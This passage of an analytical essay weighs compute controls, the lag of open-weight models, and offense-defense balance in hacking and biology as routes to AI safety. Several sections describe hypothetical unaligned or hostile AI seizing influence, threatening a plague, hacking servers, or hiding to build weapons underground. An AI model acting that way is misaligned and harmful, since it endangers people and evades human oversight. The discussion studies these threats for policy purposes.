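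If AI multiplied research labor by ten while an agency held computing fixed, progress would speed up by a factor of about 3.5 (10^0.55). If computing also grew tenfold, progress would speed up by the full factor of ten. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favors regulations that restrict computing for research. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but controlling chips slows progress at the frontier as long as experiments need them.

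Small groups may also gain less from published algorithms than large companies do. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many innovations help more as training runs get bigger. In his made-up example, a method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient, so anyone without a large cluster would miss most of the improvement.

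However, a group doesn't need to train a powerful model if it can download one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while companies keep the weights of closed models private. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

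So once a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the world may have only three to six months before anyone can download something comparable. The lead could be longer, because Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A general index is also a poor measure of any particular danger, since an open model could match a closed one at programming but lag far behind it in virology.

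Large organizations trained the models in Raschka's figures, which do not show that anyone can build such models without scarce hardware. An agency that controlled chips could forbid these organizations to publish the weights, but it would have to act before release, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copies. Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each occupy 550 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H100s. To control the use of such a model after release, an agency would have to track individual servers, which would begin to resemble the close surveillance that Christiano hoped to avoid.

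## Whether better defense could reduce the need for coordination

Nobody would need to track those servers if attacks planned with them reliably failed. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench. They are hard to regulate, but starting a pandemic is also hard if everyone can quickly get vaccines and treatments. Defense also doesn't require every state to take part, because a country that protects its own people benefits even if its neighbors do nothing.

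Whether this could work depends on who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders.

### When more effort helps the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and hacking, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

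In the hacking model, both sides search the same software for security flaws. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs one that the defender missed. If both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws and the attacker can use most of what it finds, but if both search exhaustively, the defender will already have fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

As an illustration, suppose the software has 10 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. The attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it with probability x(1 − x), so the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

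1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (x) | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

At the later stage, a defender who finds nine out of ten flaws is no safer than when hardly anyone was looking for them. Larger software is even harder to protect. With 1,000 flaws and x at 0.99, the attacker has about ten usable flaws on average and almost certainly has at least one. The defender benefits from the later stage only if it finds nearly every flaw.

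However, the two searches may not be independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favor the defender. If x is 0.5 but the defender finds 90 percent of whatever the attacker finds, the attacker's chance in the illustration falls from 94 to 40 percent.

The pattern also requires that the defender can eventually cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if it fired enough to fill the sky. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, about two get through, and if both sides fire ten times as many, about 20 do, so more investment by both sides helps only the attacker.

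### Evidence from cybersecurity

AI now offers a practical test of the hacking model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate such flaws and had tried only to make them expensive to exploit. It now writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that an attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw the defender had missed, and that this advantage shrinks when finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone.

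Mozilla may be right about Firefox. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the 271 fixes don't show how close the browser is to the last row of the table.

Defenders who find every flaw also need to deliver the fixes quickly, because a fix protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It built another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Downloadable models can do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 study in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

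Many organizations are much slower than Mozilla. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that the favorable result holds only if companies invest in defense. A hospital that runs old software and has no security staff stays at the left end of the scale while its attackers move right.

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how soon attackers can download a model as good as the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst could do and some of which need an expert with over ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times through a 32-step attack on a simulated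 company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

CAISI, a US government center that tests AI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Since Epoch and AISI used different tests, the higher figure doesn't show that the lag is growing again.

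Half a year is a useful head start for a company that can scan its code with a closed model and send out updates overnight, but it is little time for a power company that has to schedule a shutdown before it can change anything. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results measure what the models can attempt, not how often they would succeed against a well-run organization. AISI also cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026 on the same schedule, and defenders will have more time if the open models take longer.

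### Why a virus may not follow the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention attacks with pathogens only as a subject for future work. Pathogens differ from software in ways that give reason to doubt that more investment would eventually favor the defender. Software has a finite number of flaws, while the number of possible biological viruses is practically unlimited. A company can also copy a software fix to every computer at almost no cost, but a vaccine against a single virus takes far longer to deliver, and some people will refuse it.

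Giving defenders better AI may not offset the attackers' advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study suggests that biology currently favors offense and that AI may increase this advantage.

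Making a virus still takes laboratory skill, which may be harder to get from AI than knowledge is. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the whole sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few participants finished, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about those of late 2026.

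Safeguards on AI models protect less than they used to, because some of the best open models have few of them. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested the open model GLM-5.2 on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of the tasks. The test looked only at the model's responses and did not measure whether a novice could carry out the work.

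Defenders are in a better position if they aim to block infection by viruses in general. Viruses travel between people in only a few ways, and clean air protects against viruses that no one has identified yet. Whether such defenses can end an outbreak depends on how contagious the virus is, because an outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A virus that would otherwise infect three people per case dies out if defenses block more than two thirds of infections. One that spreads like measles, at around 15 people per case, dies out only if they block more than 93 percent. Filters and masks that stop 80 percent would end the first outbreak but leave the second growing threefold with each round of infection.

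### Copying the attacker's strategy

In 2019, Christiano made a more general case for optimism about defenders, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. Whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with equal resources could do something analogous and gain as much. If 99 such groups did this, humanity would keep about 99 percent of the influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

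Christiano treated this as a default assumption and listed ways it could fail. The most important is that alignment may be too hard, since people can't copy the strategy of building a very capable AI if every such AI turns against them. People also care about things other than the distant future. If they devoted only a tenth of their resources to it and the unaligned AI devoted all of its own, the AI's share of the influence would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent (1 ÷ (1 + 9.9)).

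Dai questioned whether people could copy a strategy they did not understand. An AI that respects its user's wishes will do so even when the user is mistaken, and an unaligned rival could exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that gathers money and other flexible resources for its user and keeps the user in control of them. He agreed, though, that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

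Human fragility is the exception that bears most on destructive technology. An AI that doesn't need people alive could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague, and an AI that serves people could not match that threat with a plague of its own. Christiano noted that the asymmetry might also favor people, because machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be as vulnerable as the ecosystems people rely on.

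The assumption is therefore most convincing for peaceful competition. Copying a rival's good investments or faster factory building enlarges the defender's share, whereas releasing the virus would destroy what the defender wants to protect. Copying is also no use against a sect whose members are ready to die. The defender cannot threaten them with anything they fear, so it has to stop the attack rather than deter it.

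### Defenders who obey the law

In 2022, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that aligned AI may not be enough to protect the world from out-of-control AI, because many kinds of destruction are much easier to cause than to defend against. The people in charge of aligned AI would also hesitate to let it do anything illegal, dangerous or widely unpopular, even where effective defense required it, while an out-of-control AI would not be held back in this way.

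*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes how these legal limits would constrain defensive AIs. A security company's AI could guard its clients' computers but would have few rights outside them. A police AI would have to wait for a crime in its own territory, and an army's AI could act abroad only at the risk of starting a war. Meanwhile, a hostile AI could break into any server it chose and hire people with stolen money.

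Christiano acknowledges that defenders also have advantages. They can raise money openly and work with the authorities, and the public has more reason to trust them. They could also combine several imperfect protections. If each of three independent layers stops 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. That would be excellent protection against burglary, but a thousand attempts would still give the attackers a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If one success is fatal, the number of attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the defense.

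A hostile AI might also avoid the defenses until it was strong enough to defeat them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that as more people acquire AI that can improve itself, someone will tell theirs to hide and build up its own factories, underground if necessary, until it has a weapon that works. Governments could make hiding harder by tracking advanced chips and large power users, but that is also a form of coordination.

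These arguments can lead people to conclude that the first group with powerful aligned AI should use it to stop everyone else. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* shows how much that conclusion depends on offense being easier than defense. If defense is at least as easy, building defenses makes as much sense as striking first. Byrnes's objection is strongest for the virus and much weaker for software, because owners can legally repair their own systems without changing anyone else's.

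### Two programs

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a program called d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants to use technology to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He assumes that attackers may appear anywhere, including in the agency meant to provide protection.

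Christiano describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices can detect the virus in the air a day after scientists sequence it, and instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities are due within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak disappears within two months. No one has to watch the population or find out who released the virus. The scenario is plausible for a disease somewhat worse than Covid. For one that spreads as easily as measles, the filters would have to prevent much more of the transmission and be installed before the outbreak.

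Buterin was especially persuaded by the objection that superintelligence may come before the world has time to build these defenses. He would respond first with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips could require new signatures every week from three international bodies, and would all stop if any of the three refused. d/acc aims to avoid central control, but this emergency measure would require the chips' manufacturers and the major powers to cooperate before the emergency.

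Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat states and terrorists differently. They assume that states want to survive and will respond to threats. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They suggest that states keep it stable by making their data centers more transparent, putting them far from cities and explaining clearly how they would escalate.

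Against terrorists, the strategy relies on denying access. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and AI services would detect and block malicious requests. This resembles the existing system for nuclear materials, and it fits the evidence that biology favors the attacker. The strategy needs less agreement than a singleton-lite, because rival states can deter one another without a common authority. But deterrence works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, and sabotage meant to prevent a war could start one if it is mistaken or badly judged.

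Open models make both programs harder. Denying access works only if every country able to produce dangerous weights keeps them private. Buterin is wary of liability rules that would push developers toward closed models, and d/acc would need its protections working by the time the weights are public. Based on the 2026 figures for hacking, that leaves about half a year, far less time than it would take to replace the ventilation in the world's schools and offices.
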